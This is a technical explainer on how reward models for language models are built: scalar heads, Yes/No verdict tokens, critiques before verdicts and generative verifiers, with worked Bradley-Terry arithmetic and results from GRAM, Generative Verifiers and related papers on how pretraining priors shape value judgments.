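# Reward as next-token prediction and the pretraining priors it brings into value judgments

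## Reward models, next-token prediction and native formats

A reward model scores responses so that developers can train another model towards high scores or choose the best of its outputs. For language, developers usually build one from an existing language model. They either add a new output that returns a number, or ask for the judgment in text ("Which of these two responses is better?") and read it from the words the model predicts next. The second method keeps the model predicting text, as it was first trained to do, and directly uses what it learned from that training. This includes a good deal about correctness, helpfulness and morality, along with habits of wording, a bias towards familiar text and the values of the people who wrote the training corpus.

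### Predicting the next token

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes for every token in its vocabulary the probability that this one comes next. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, give a compact notation for the two parts of the computation. A large neural network takes in the sequence and produces a hidden state *h*, a long list of numbers that encodes the text so far. The output layer, a matrix *U* with one row for each token in the vocabulary, then turns *h* into a score (a "logit") for each token, by multiplying that token's row with *h*. A function called softmax exponentiates the logits and divides each by their sum, which makes them probabilities. The probability of a whole response *y* to a prompt *x* is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

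$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{k} \mathrm{softmax}(U h_{x, y_{<k}})_{y_k}$$

Pretraining runs this computation over an enormous body of text and adjusts the network and the output layer to make the tokens that actually came next more probable. Nobody labels any of the text as true, good or kind. A model with only pretraining therefore does little besides continue text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta. Given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it names George W. Bush and then continues with the governor of Florida, an executive order and facts about the 2009 calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops. Both models had the fact, but the later training changed how the model used it.

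Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of data. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies example responses and minimises the same loss as in pretraining, the negative log-probability of each next token. A base model is the model from which someone builds an assistant or a reward model.

### Learning values from judgments

People find it hard to write down what they want. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should scramble an egg. Its reward would have to be a function of sensor readings, and a simple function that roughly captures the task will often produce behaviour that scores well but isn't what people wanted. Demonstrations help only where a person can perform the task. But people can often recognise good behaviour that they can't define or demonstrate, and in some domains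 they find it easier to compare two attempts than to score one.

Christiano and colleagues showed contractors pairs of video clips, one to two seconds long, from simulated robots and Atari games, and asked which clip was better. The contractors took three to five seconds per pair on average. About an hour of this feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task for which nobody had written a reward.

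Another reason to rely on judgments is that many requests to language models have no correct answer. Lambert prints two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, written by different chatbots, and asks which is better. Readers can't look up the answer as they could look up who is president. Moral questions mostly have no answer to look up either, although moral advice can contain factual errors.

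Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model so that its outputs earn more reward, needs far more scores than people can supply. Christiano and colleagues therefore fitted a reward model to the human comparisons they had and used its scores as the reward in training. Developers later applied this method to chatbots as reinforcement learning from human feedback.

The step from comparisons to scores relies on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that also serves to rank players from match results. It gives each response a score *r* and assumes that

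$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(r(A) - r(B)), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

where the sigmoid σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Say that *r*(A) is 2.0 and *r*(B) is 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and the formula gives A an 82 percent chance of winning the comparison. Scores of 12.0 and 10.5 would give the same 82 percent, because only the difference counts. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the human choice. If the labeller picked A, the loss is 0.20 and the scores barely move. If the labeller picked B, the loss is 1.70, and training pushes *r*(A) down and *r*(B) up.

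The formula treats disagreement as noise around a single underlying strength for each response, which is a limitation when modelling values. If labellers split evenly on a pair because half prize honesty and half prize kindness, the two responses get equal scores, just as they would if no labeller had a preference.

The simplest use of a trained reward model is best-of-N selection, which means generating N responses to one prompt, scoring them all and keeping the one with the highest score. In one row of a worked example by Lambert, four responses score 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, so selection returns the first. Selection doesn't change the model that wrote the responses. It needs only the order of responses to the same prompt, which comparisons supply. A larger N makes good responses more likely to appear, but also responses that the reward model overrates.

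### One judgment posed four ways

Suppose a user's friend has spent five years on a novel and wants the user's opinion of it. The user found it dull and asks what to say. Response A advises telling the friend so gently, beginning with the parts that worked. Response B advises saying that the book was wonderful, since it is already in print and the friend will be happy. A developer can get a model's judgment on this pair in four ways. Three are native formats, meaning that the model answers by predicting text, as it did in pretraining.

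| Way of posing the judgment | What the model receives | What the developer reads | Native format? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar head | The user's question and one response | A number from a new linear layer | No |
| Verdict token | The question, one or both responses, and a request for a verdict | The probability of a token such as A or Yes | Yes |
| Critique, then verdict | The same, with a request for reasons first | The critique and the verdict that follows it | Yes |
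| Probability of the response | The question, with the response as its continuation | The log-probability of the response's own tokens | Yes, but no text asks for a judgment |

Names for the types of reward model vary. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) uses "discriminative" for models with a scalar head, "generative" for models that give their verdict in text, and "implicit" for models that use the response's own probability.

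For a scalar head, the developer replaces the output layer *U* with a single row of adjustable numbers, *u*. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes this replacement as the general practice for reward models that output only a score. The network processes the question with response A, and the new layer turns the hidden state at the last token, *h*, into a score, *r* = *u* · *h*. A second pass scores response B. The numbers in *u* start with no useful values, so Bradley-Terry training has to find them. The developer never tells the model in words what "better" means, so the model has to learn it from the comparisons alone.

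A scalar head still uses the pretrained network's hidden state, so pretraining influences its scores too. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) argue in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* that changing the task from next-token prediction can distort the pretrained representations and weaken the model on unfamiliar data.

A reward model that gives its verdict as a token can keep the language model's output layer. In *GRAM*, Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025) prompt the model with the user's input, both responses and an instruction to return "A" or "B" according to quality, relevance and clarity, then read the probability of the letter. Because the order of the responses can affect the result, they run the comparison in both orders and average. The format also works for a single response. In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) ask "Is the answer correct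 (Yes/No)?" about a solution to a reasoning problem and use the probability of "Yes" as its score.

The arithmetic underneath is closer to that of the scalar head than the difference in format suggests. When only two verdict tokens share the probability, softmax reduces to a sigmoid of the difference between their logits:

$$P(\text{"A"}) = \sigma\big((U_A - U_B) \cdot h\big)$$

Wang and colleagues use this to show that their training on verdict tokens minimises a Bradley-Terry loss plus a regularising term. So both formats reduce a hidden state to one number by a weighted sum. The scalar head starts with new weights, while the verdict token uses the rows for "A" and "B", which were already trained in pretraining. With the verdict token, the hidden state also reflects the wording of the instruction. If the instruction asked for kindness instead of quality, *h* would change and the verdict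 might too, without further training. A scalar head that scores only a question and response has no such instruction to vary.

The developer can also ask the model for reasons before its verdict. Lambert reproduces a judge prompt from MT-Bench, an evaluation of chatbots. The instructions are to act as an impartial judge, compare the two responses in a short explanation, disregard their order and length, and finish with a letter for A, B or a tie. ("Judge" has become the usual word for any language model prompted to evaluate a response.) The model then predicts the verdict from text that includes its whole critique. If the model writes that response B recommends a lie, that will probably make a verdict for A more likely, and a reader can see the remark. The procedure is partly random because the model can write different critiques of the same response and reach different verdicts, so Zhang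 and colleagues average the probability of "Yes" over 32 critiques.

A developer can also score responses by their probability, without asking the model to judge them. The developer gives the model the user's question followed by response A, adds up the log-probabilities of A's tokens, and does the same for B. Each total measures how expected the response is as a continuation of the question. A response that advises a white lie therefore scores higher if the pretraining text is full of people advising them. An unusual word lowers a response's total, whatever the merit of its advice. Length also matters, because each extra token can only lower the total.

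Trained versions correct for part of this by subtracting the log-probability under a reference model. The result, multiplied by a constant, is the implicit reward. Razin and colleagues point out that an implicit reward model and one with a scalar head can share their data, loss function and base model, and differ only in how they compute the reward. That difference alone is enough to make them generalise differently.

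### What the pretraining prior contains

In Bayesian statistics, a prior is the probability someone assigns to a hypothesis before seeing the evidence. Multiplying the prior odds by the strength of the evidence gives the posterior odds. For example, a judge might favour response A at four to one before it has any preference data. If each human label for B counts two to one the other way, A still leads at two to one after one label, the odds are even after two, and B leads after three. The prior decides the outcome when labels are scarce, but has little effect once there are many relevant ones.

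*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) makes the correspondence exact for one common kind of training, in which a model earns reward but pays a penalty for drifting away from its pretrained version π₀. The best possible result of that training is

$$\pi^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_0(x)\, \exp(r(x)/\beta)$$

Here π₀ is the prior, the exponential of the reward is the evidence, β sets the penalty for moving away from π₀, and *Z* makes the probabilities sum to one. If π₀ gives one text four times the probability of another, the less likely text needs a reward about 1.4β higher to become equally probable. The Bayesian reading is looser for a reward model, which learns from labels by gradient descent. Its pretraining prior is whatever it favours because of its pretraining text, before any training on preference data.

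That prior includes knowledge of concepts. A model trained on countless stories of lies, feedback and hurt feelings can represent the fact that response B recommends a lie, without a labeller having taught it to. The prior also includes habits of wording. "Yes" may be more common than "No" after a certain kind of question, and a stock phrase is probable whatever it recommends. The prior holds substantive values too, meaning leanings about which should win when honesty and kindness conflict, and these persist in finished reward models. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports that reward models built on Meta's Llama favour words of agency (roughly, achievement and independence), while those built on Google's Gemma favour words of communion (roughly, closeness to others), and that the base models show the same leanings.

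Simple changes can separate these ingredients. If we reword response B without altering its advice, or swap the order of the two responses, any change in the verdict is probably due to wording. Knowledge and values are harder to separate, but two judges can agree that B recommends a lie and still disagree about whether the friend is better off hearing it.

Pretraining priors matter for learning human values because labels cover few cases, and the model relies on its prior for the rest. The prior may supply the knowledge that praising a friend's dull novel is a kind of deception. Labellers then don't need to teach the concept, and their preference for honesty, if they have one, can extend to situations they never saw. Or the prior may supply a ruling that deception between friends is acceptable, or that it never is. The model then has an answer nobody chose, on a question where the labellers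 might have had a view. In both cases, the developer sees a somewhat higher probability on one token. An answer key would expose an error in arithmetic, but there is none for the friend's novel. For each way of posing a judgment, researchers need to establish how much knowledge and how much unchosen opinion it lets through, and when relying on the prior helps a system learn the values of the people it serves.

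## How a yes-or-no token reuses what pretraining learned

A scalar head and a verdict token can use the same network and learn from the same labels, but the verdict token's output weights come from pretraining, while the scalar head's are new. This difference affects what the model can do before it sees any labels and how much it then has to learn from them.

### Borrowed weights and new ones

In the earlier example of the friend's dull novel, a developer shows the model the question and one response, then adds "Is this good advice (Yes/No)?" In a simplified version, the model's hidden state *h* has only two numbers, the first high for honest responses and the second high for flattering ones. Real hidden states have hundreds or thousands of numbers, and few have such a clear meaning. Response A, the gentle truth, gives *h* = (1, 0.2). Response B, the white lie, gives *h* = (0.3, 0.9).

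The log-odds of Yes against No are (*U*<sub>Yes</sub> − *U*<sub>No</sub>) · *h*. Say that after pretraining the difference between the two rows is (2, −1). Then

$$A:\; 2(1) - 1(0.2) = 1.8, \quad \sigma(1.8) = 0.86 \qquad\qquad B:\; 2(0.3) - 1(0.9) = -0.3, \quad \sigma(-0.3) = 0.43$$

The model scores A higher before it is trained on any preference labels. A scalar head that starts at *u* = (0, 0) gives both responses a score of zero, and one that starts with random weights ranks them arbitrarily. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends small random weights or zeros for initialising a value head, a similar one-number output that estimates future reward during reinforcement learning.

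Now suppose a labeller marks A as better and the scalar head is trained on that label. The Bradley-Terry loss moves *u* along *h*<sub>A</sub> − *h*<sub>B</sub>, which is (0.7, −0.7). With a step size of 1, *u* becomes (0.35, −0.35), and the head scores A at 0.28 and B at −0.21. It ranks this pair correctly, but it gives honesty and the absence of flattery equal weight, because one comparison can't show which of them the labeller cared about. Suppose response C is honest but also flattering, with *h* = (0.8, 0.9), and response D is noncommittal, with *h* = (0.3, 0.3). The verdict token scores C higher, at 0.7 against 0.3, while the head scores D slightly higher. Training the head to weigh the two features correctly takes more labels, and a real head has thousands of weights to learn.

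The weights taken from pretraining may be wrong, since nobody decided that, for example, honesty should count twice as much as flattery. If the labellers prefer D to C, the verdict token initially favours C, and training on the labels has to correct this. A general tendency to answer "Yes" could also bias every verdict in the same direction.

Reading a verdict token need not take more computation than reading a scalar head. *RLBFF* (2025) describes a reward model built from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct whose score is the log-probability of Yes minus that of No, which is the log-odds above. Computing this score requires generating only one token. The prompt also states a principle for the model to judge by.

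A scalar head is also harder to inspect because its output isn't tied to a word. The usual tools for studying language models report results for particular tokens, so *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the internals of reward models, replaces them.

### Why predicting words helps with judging

Reusing pretrained weights helps only if the next word carries information about the judgment. *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (Saunshi, Malladi and Arora, 2020) works out conditions under which it does. Its example is deciding whether a film review is positive. One could compare the probabilities of ":)" and ":(" after the review, but most of the probability goes to words that start a new sentence, such as "The". Adding "This movie is" to the end of the review makes adjectives likely, and the probabilities of "good" and "boring" are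 better evidence than those of the emoticons.

They call a task natural if a weighted sum of next-word probabilities solves it well. For a natural task, they prove that

$$\text{classification loss} \;\le\; \tau + \sqrt{\frac{2B^2\epsilon}{\gamma}}$$

Here ε is the gap between the model's next-word loss and the lowest possible loss, and τ is the loss that would remain even if the model predicted words perfectly. *B* limits the size of the weights, and has to be larger when the informative words are rare. The coverage γ measures how much of the pretraining text resembles the task. If such texts make up a thousandth of the corpus, γ is 0.001 and the second term is about 32 times larger than at full coverage. That is a worst case, in which the model makes all its errors on those texts, but it suggests caution about kinds of judgment that people have written little about.

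The bound assumes that someone has chosen the best weights for the words, but a developer who only compares the probabilities of Yes and No has fixed the weights in advance. Even a perfect model of the corpus would then give the verdicts the corpus's writers would have given, including those the labellers reject, so better prediction of the same text can't remove that error.

Saunshi and colleagues tested the idea on sentences from film reviews with a small version of GPT-2. They trained linear classifiers on different parts of its output and compared them with fine-tuning the whole network. A classifier that used the probabilities of a few obvious words was 78.7 percent accurate, and one that used up to 30 relevant words was 82.6 percent accurate. Using the full hidden state of 768 numbers raised accuracy to 87.5 percent, and fine-tuning reached 91.4 percent. The probabilities of a few words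 were therefore enough to classify most sentences correctly, but the hidden state held useful information that those probabilities lacked. A scalar head can learn to use that information if it has enough labels.

### How many labels a prompt saves

Researchers measured how much training data a prompt saves in text classification several years before they compared the formats in reward models. In *How Many Data Points is a Prompt Worth?*, Le Scao and Rush (2021) fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on eight tasks, using either a new classification head or a prompt. The model has 355 million parameters and was pretrained to fill in missing words rather than predict the next one. In an example from one task, BoolQ, the prompted model reads a passage on posthumous marriage and a question about whether someone can marry a dead person in France, then fills a blank with "Yes" or "No".

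The experiment took 1,892 training runs, with training sets ranging from ten examples to all the available data. Le Scao and Rush compared how many examples the two versions needed to reach the same accuracy, then averaged the difference over the accuracy levels both reached. The prompt saved about 3,506 examples on MNLI, 752 on BoolQ and 282 on RTE. MNLI and RTE, the smaller of the two, both test whether one sentence follows from another. On WiC, which tests whether a word has the same sense in two sentences, the prompted version needed 424 more examples than the version with a new head.

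They also ran a control that bears on the vector example. They kept the prompt but replaced answer words such as "yes" and "no" with random first names, whose rows in the output layer carry no information about the task. If the saving came mainly from the meaning of the answer words, it should have disappeared. On CB, a task with only 250 examples, it nearly did, since the meaningful words accounted for 78 of the 90 examples that the prompt saved. On MNLI, however, the version with first names still saved 3,355 examples compared with the new head, and almost all of the benefit came from phrasing the task as a blank to fill. The model can quickly learn from labels which name stands for which answer, while the wording around the blank still shapes the hidden state. For a reward model with more than a handful of labels, this suggests that the question in the prompt matters more than the pretrained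 meaning of "Yes".

*A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2022) offers an explanation for why so few examples can suffice. If a prompt turns the task into something the network can almost do already, training barely has to change the network. Training a linear approximation of the network around its pretrained weights should then work about as well as training the network itself. They prove a version of this for very wide networks, provided the error at the start of training shrinks towards zero as the network gets wider. A randomly initialised head can't meet that condition, because its first answers are poor however good the pretrained network is.

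Their experiments used RoBERTa-base on 14 tasks, with 16 or 64 examples per class. With a prompt, the linear approximation did about as well as fine-tuning on 12 tasks, and on 8 of those, training also stayed close to linear when measured directly. With a new head, the approximation fell up to 16 percentage points behind fine-tuning on tasks where the gap with a prompt was only 3. The test gave the new head an advantage, because they had fitted it to the labels before the comparison.

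To resemble pretraining, a task needs a good prompt, not just a blank at the end of the text. Malladi and colleagues classified types of question using a prompt that was only a colon. With 16 examples per class, the approximation reached 56.0 percent, while fine-tuning reached 80.3 percent. They suspect that the colon gave the model too little information about the task.

### What a new head does to the network below it

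Developers usually train the new head and the network together, which could cause the distortion of pretrained representations that Pan and colleagues warn of. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) analyse this in a simplified linear model in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*. At first the head's outputs are far off, so training makes large corrections to both the head and the network's features (the numbers the network computes to describe an input). The features change only for inputs that resemble the training examples, and the head adapts to the changed features. Other inputs keep their old features, which the head no longer fits. If the labels were all about homework help, for instance, training might change the features for homework and adapt the head to them, so that the head scores advice about friendship inaccurately.

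Kumar and colleagues prove a lower limit on the error for unfamiliar inputs. The limit rises with the distance between the head's starting weights and the ideal ones, and it applies whether the head starts with zero or random weights. It holds throughout training, so stopping early can't bring the error below it.

They then tested ordinary neural networks on image recognition. Training a new head and the network together gave an average accuracy of 85.1 percent on familiar kinds of images and 59.3 percent on unfamiliar ones. Freezing the network and training only the head gave 82.9 and 66.2 percent. Training the head first and then everything together gave the best results, 85.7 and 68.9 percent. On a dataset of animal photographs, this order moved the features less than a tenth as far as training everything from the start. As the theory predicts, the features of familiar images moved further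 than those of unfamiliar ones, but only by about an eighth.

A verdict token is a bit like a head that has already been trained, except that pretraining fitted it to ordinary text and not to the developer's labels. The results are therefore a reason to expect it to do better than a scalar head on unfamiliar questions. Training the head alone for a while first might help scalar heads too, and it takes little compute. But the results come from image models, and Kumar and colleagues found the advantage only where the pretrained features were good and the new images differed a lot from the old.

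### GRAM and the comparison on reward models

In their work on GRAM, Wang and colleagues compared the two formats by training reward models from two instruction-tuned Llama models on comparisons from the Unified-Feedback dataset. They tested each reward model on held-out comparisons from the same dataset and on RewardBench, a benchmark covering chat, safety and reasoning. Each cell below gives the accuracy in percent for the 8-billion-parameter model, then for the 3-billion-parameter model.

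| Reward model | Unified-Feedback (familiar) | RewardBench (unfamiliar) |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar head | 69.3 / 68.3 | 74.1 / 72.8 |
| Scalar head, pretrained features frozen | 66.6 / 63.0 | 74.9 / 70.5 |
| Scalar head, with an added loss for predicting response text | 72.7 / 65.6 | 77.4 / 71.2 |
| Verdict token | 66.8 / 65.3 | 80.0 / 78.8 |
| GRAM | 70.4 / 70.6 | 85.1 / 83.6 |

The plain scalar head did better on familiar comparisons, and the plain verdict token did better by about six points on unfamiliar ones. Kumar and colleagues' theory predicts this pattern, but the second and third rows suggest distortion is a partial explanation at best. If distortion were the main problem, freezing the features should have closed much of the gap on RewardBench, but it raised the larger model's score by 0.8 points and lowered the smaller model's by 2.3. Adding the text-prediction loss also helped the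 larger model and hurt the smaller one.

The two models differ in their input as well as their output format. The scalar head reads one response at a time, while the verdict-token model reads both responses and an instruction. Wang and colleagues suggest that this longer, more varied input discourages overfitting by making the training task harder. That could explain the result even if the borrowed rows for "A" and "B" contributed nothing. Those letters mean little until the instruction defines them. Razin and colleagues found that, after training, a model that judges a single response and uses the probability of "Yes" as the reward generalises much like a scalar head.

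GRAM adds a stage before training on preference labels. In this first stage, the model learns to write two responses to the same prompt, one after the other, with no label showing which is better. This is meant to teach it what responses look like and how they differ. In the second stage, it learns from labelled comparisons to predict the letter of the preferred response.

The second stage uses label smoothing, which means training the model to give the labelled answer a probability slightly below one. Let *z* be the logit for A minus the logit for B, and let ε now be the share of probability that goes to the other letter. When the labeller prefers A, the loss is

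$$-(1-\epsilon)\log\sigma(z) - \epsilon\log\sigma(-z) \;=\; -\log\sigma(z) + \epsilon z$$

The two sides are equal because log σ(−*z*) equals log σ(*z*) − *z*. The first term on the right is the Bradley-Terry loss with *z* in place of the difference between two scores. The second term penalises a large *z*. With ε at 0.1, the value Wang and colleagues used, the loss is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 0.9, where *z* is about 2.2. A plain Bradley-Terry loss keeps falling as *z* grows, so it encourages ever more confidence in each label, including mistaken ones.

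Despite the equation, a verdict-token model differs from a scalar head. A scalar head scores each response separately, so its rankings are always consistent. A verdict-token model computes *z* from both responses together, so it can rank A above B, B above C, and C above A.

Most of GRAM's improvement over a plain verdict token seems to come from the unlabelled stage. Leaving out that stage lowered the RewardBench score by 3.9 points, while leaving out label smoothing lowered the smaller model's score by 1.5. The topic of the unlabelled text matters too. In a test on judging summaries, every model received 5,000 labelled comparisons. A model without the unlabelled stage scored 56.5 percent. Adding that stage with 100,000 general response pairs raised the score to 71.6 percent, or to 67.4 percent when Wang and colleagues removed everything about summarisation. When all the pairs were summaries,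 the score was 74.7 percent. This fits the role of coverage in Saunshi and colleagues' bound.

The full GRAM model needed only 3,000 labelled comparisons of summaries to reach 75.6 percent accuracy, close to the 77.8 percent of a model trained on all 92,000. Pretraining alone doesn't explain why it needed so few, because its base model had been instruction-tuned and GRAM had already been trained on general preference labels.

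### When labels are plentiful

A head start matters less as labels accumulate. A prompt saves 3,506 of MNLI's 392,702 examples, less than one percent, and Le Scao and Rush note that prompts add less accuracy on large datasets. In the GRAM experiments, the scalar head already beat the plain verdict token on familiar comparisons. It still trailed on RewardBench, but better data can make up far more than that gap. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) lists a scalar-head model from the Skywork series, also built on Llama 3.1 8B, that scores 93.1 on RewardBench, 19 points above Wang and colleagues' scalar head. GRAM reached 91.6 with more labelled data. A newer Skywork model with a scalar head, built on Qwen3 8B, scores 93.7 on RewardBench and averages 83.2 across RewardBench and two harder benchmarks.

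But labels help a scalar head catch up only on the questions they cover, and even a very large dataset may contain few comparisons about flattering a friend.

The results so far concern static accuracy, meaning agreement with labels on a fixed test set. The verdict token's advantage is smaller when the reward model is used to train another model. *RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the group behind GRAM, compared a scalar-head model with a generative one, both starting from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and trained on the same labels. The generative model was clearly better at ranking responses, but most of its advantage disappeared in reinforcement learning. It wrote out its reasoning before the verdict, so the comparison didn't test the token alone.

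They trace the problem to using the probability of the verdict as the reward. After the model has written its reasons, that probability is often close to zero or one, so it barely reflects how much better a response is. Even without written reasons, probabilities compress large differences. Log-odds of 0, 4 and 6 become probabilities of 0.5, 0.982 and 0.998, so the second step is half the size of the first in log-odds but only about a thirtieth of it in probability. *RLBFF* avoids this compression by using the log-odds as the reward. Wang, Zhu and colleagues instead have the model compare the responses with one another and reward each according to how many comparisons it wins. This raised the trained model's score on AlpacaEval2, a chatbot benchmark, from 35.8 to 41.3 percent.

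## Generative verifiers for answers that can be checked

Unlike a scalar head, a reward model that writes an explanation before its verdict gives the verdict as a word and can use the explanation to reach it. Researchers can measure the effects of these two differences separately on problems with known answers, because an answer key shows which verdicts are wrong. Zhang and colleagues did this with school mathematics and simple word puzzles.

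### Learning to answer Yes or No

Their mathematics data came from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. They generated 50 solutions to each of about 7,200 problems and kept at most 16 correct and 16 incorrect ones per problem. After each solution they put their Yes/No question, *I*, and trained Google's Gemma models with the usual next-token loss to predict "Yes" after correct solutions and "No" after incorrect ones. In symbols, the score of a new solution *y* to a problem *x* is

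$$r(x, y) = p(\text{Yes} \mid x, y, I)$$

The scalar verifier in the comparison also learned from correct and incorrect solutions. Neither verifier needs the Bradley-Terry formula, because each solution has its own label.

A verifier that answers in text can also learn to write solutions. Zhang and colleagues trained theirs on a mixed loss:

$$L = L_{\text{verify}} + \lambda L_{\text{solve}}$$

The second term is the next-token loss on correct solutions, given only the problem. For GSM8K, λ was 1/4. Adding this term improved verification on every task, although too much training on solutions made it worse. Training models to check solutions step by step also made them better at writing solutions. That gain was larger on the word puzzles, where the training examples of checking had no errors, than on GSM8K, where some had errors. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*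 (2026) studies the same effect by training models to verify so that they become better at solving.

### Reasons before the verdict

In the fuller version, the verifier first reads the instruction "Let's verify step by step" and writes a rationale *v*, which goes through the solution line by line. Only then does it answer the Yes/No question. The final score is the average over *K* rationales, usually 32:

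$$r(x, y) = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{i=1}^{K} p(\text{Yes} \mid x, y, v_i, I)$$

One of their examples is about Tim, who cancels a $60 cable package. He replaces it with Netflix for $10 a month and a bundle of Hulu and Disney Plus, which normally cost $10 each, at a 20 percent discount. The solution under test takes the 20 percent off $10 instead of $20, as if the word "each" were missing, so it prices the bundle at $8 and puts Tim's savings at $42. The bundle actually costs $16, so he saves $34.

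The scalar verifier gave this solution a score of 0.999. The generative verifier calculated the price of the bundle, marked the $8 as incorrect and gave a score of 0.0015. That score is the average probability of "Yes" across 32 rationales, so none of them can have ended with a probability above 5 percent.

The rationales were more divided on other errors. In a problem about the equation of a line, a solution simplified an expression to 3x/2 − 23/2 instead of 3x/2 − 13. The scalar verifier scored this solution 0.827 and the generative one scored it 0.438. If each rationale's verdict was close to certain, about 14 of the 32 ended by calling the solution correct. Both verifiers had been trained only on grade-school problems, and this one came from MATH, a set of high-school competition problems.

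### How much the format contributes

Gemini 1.0 Pro solved 73 percent of GSM8K problems with a single answer to each, and 93.4 percent when a generative verifier chose among 16 of its solutions. Any decent verifier improves on a single answer because it has several to choose from, so a fairer baseline is a scalar verifier choosing from the same solutions. Zhang and colleagues report both baselines, as percentages of problems solved, for four mathematics tests from MMLU, a large exam benchmark. Each verifier was trained on grade-school mathematics and chose among 32 solutions.

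| Test | One unaided answer | Scalar verifier | Generative verifier with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 80.1 | 90.6 | 91.1 |
| High-school mathematics | 52.2 | 74.8 | 76.1 |
| College mathematics | 47.6 | 53.0 | 56.1 |
| Abstract algebra | 37.9 | 50.0 | 53.5 |

In abstract algebra, the generative verifier improved on unaided answers by 15.6 points and the scalar verifier by 12.1. The generative verifier's advantage over the scalar verifier was 3.5 points there and half a point in elementary mathematics.

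The Yes/No format isn't the main source of that advantage. Zhang and colleagues found that the generative verifier was comparable to the scalar verifier or slightly better when it gave its verdict without reasons. By default it had also learned to write solutions, which may explain some of this small difference. Adding reasons improved the results substantially. Averaging over several rationales doesn't fully explain the advantage, since a single rationale per solution was enough to beat the scalar verifier on college mathematics.

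A verdict token does poorly on this kind of problem when the model hasn't been trained to give verdicts. In a GSM8K test described in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026), one model proposed an answer and a second judged whether it was correct, "Yes or No", without reasoning first. The probability of "Yes" was far less informative than the second model's perplexity on the same answer, which is higher when the model assigns the answer's tokens lower probability. Perplexity was itself weak, averaging 0.618 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

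The pretrained association between "Yes" and good solutions therefore seems to contribute little here. Pretraining helps more by enabling the model to work through the problem in text and produce the right price to compare with the wrong one. A scalar head could in principle use a finished rationale too, but a model that still predicts words would have to write it.

The word puzzles involved sorting words alphabetically or joining their last letters. A program wrote the rationales in the training data, so they were flawless. The verifiers were trained on lists of two to four words and tested on longer ones. The share of puzzles solved rose from 5 percent without a verifier to 45.3 percent with one, close to what a perfect verifier would have achieved. Most of the unsolved puzzles had no correct candidate solution.

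### Where the training rationales come from

No program can write rationales for GSM8K, and having people write them is expensive, so Zhang and colleagues had Gemini 1.0 Pro write them. Keeping every rationale whose verdict matched the answer key would have let in bad ones, because a model that guesses between Yes and No is right half the time.

If 60 of 100 rationales are sound and reach the right verdict, and the other 40 are guesses, the filter keeps the 60 and about 20 guesses that happen to be right. Guesses then still make up a quarter of the training data. To raise the share of sound rationales before filtering, Zhang and colleagues also showed Gemini a reference solution, meaning another solution that reached the correct answer. If that makes 90 of the 100 sound, the filter keeps about 95, of which only 5 are guesses. In their experiments, reference solutions made the verifier significantly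 better. Training on several rationales per solution also helped, perhaps because their errors differ and partly cancel out.

The answer checker also makes mistakes. It sometimes rejects a correct answer written in an unusual form, and it accepts solutions that reach the right answer by faulty steps. So Zhang and colleagues used only solutions for which more than half of the rationales agreed with the checker.

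The verifier has no access to a reference solution, either in training or in use. But the rationales it learns from compare each step with an "Expected Answer", so it learns to solve the problem again and compare the results. In the streaming example, it writes this heading and then works out the bundle's price under it.

Filtering by verdict can't guarantee that the verifier learns good reasons. In another example, a solution simplifies √53 to 7 + 2 = 9. The verifier correctly rejects it, but its rationale includes the false claim that √53 is a prime number. (53 is prime, but √53 isn't a whole number.) This rationale would have passed the filter because the verdict was correct.

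A stricter filter on training rationales can also make a verifier worse. In *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained one kind of generative verifier to judge whole solutions and another to judge every step. For the second kind, they kept only rationales that matched the step labels up to the first error. In mathematics, where people had labelled the steps, the two kinds performed about equally well. For questions from 14 subjects, including law and health, a language model had labelled the steps, and the labels were less reliable. The strict filter kept 94,156 rationales, compared with 171,780 for whole solutions, and mostly discarded those for long solutions. The step-by-step verifier did badly, especially on long solutions and in subjects where the filter had changed the range of solution lengths most.

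### The cost of reasoning

Writing 32 rationales takes far more computation than one pass through a scalar verifier, so comparisons that give each method the same number of solutions favour the generative one. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, gave the methods equal budgets instead. They compared generative verifiers with majority voting, which needs no verifier: the model solves the problem many times and the most common answer wins. With *S* solutions and *V* rationales for each, the cost is proportional to

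$$C = S(1 + \lambda V)$$

where λ is now the length of a rationale relative to a solution. Their rationales could be twice as long as the solutions, so λ was 2. With 32 rationales, writing and checking one solution costs as much as writing 65 without checking them.

The comparison used Llama 3.1 8B on MATH. The verifier matched majority voting with a quarter as many solutions, but it needed 8 times as much total computation to do so, and 128 times as much to beat voting's best result by 3.8 percent. Voting stops improving at around 128 solutions, so beyond that point the verifier is a better use of extra computation. The verifier helped most on hard problems, with relative gains of up to 30 percent.

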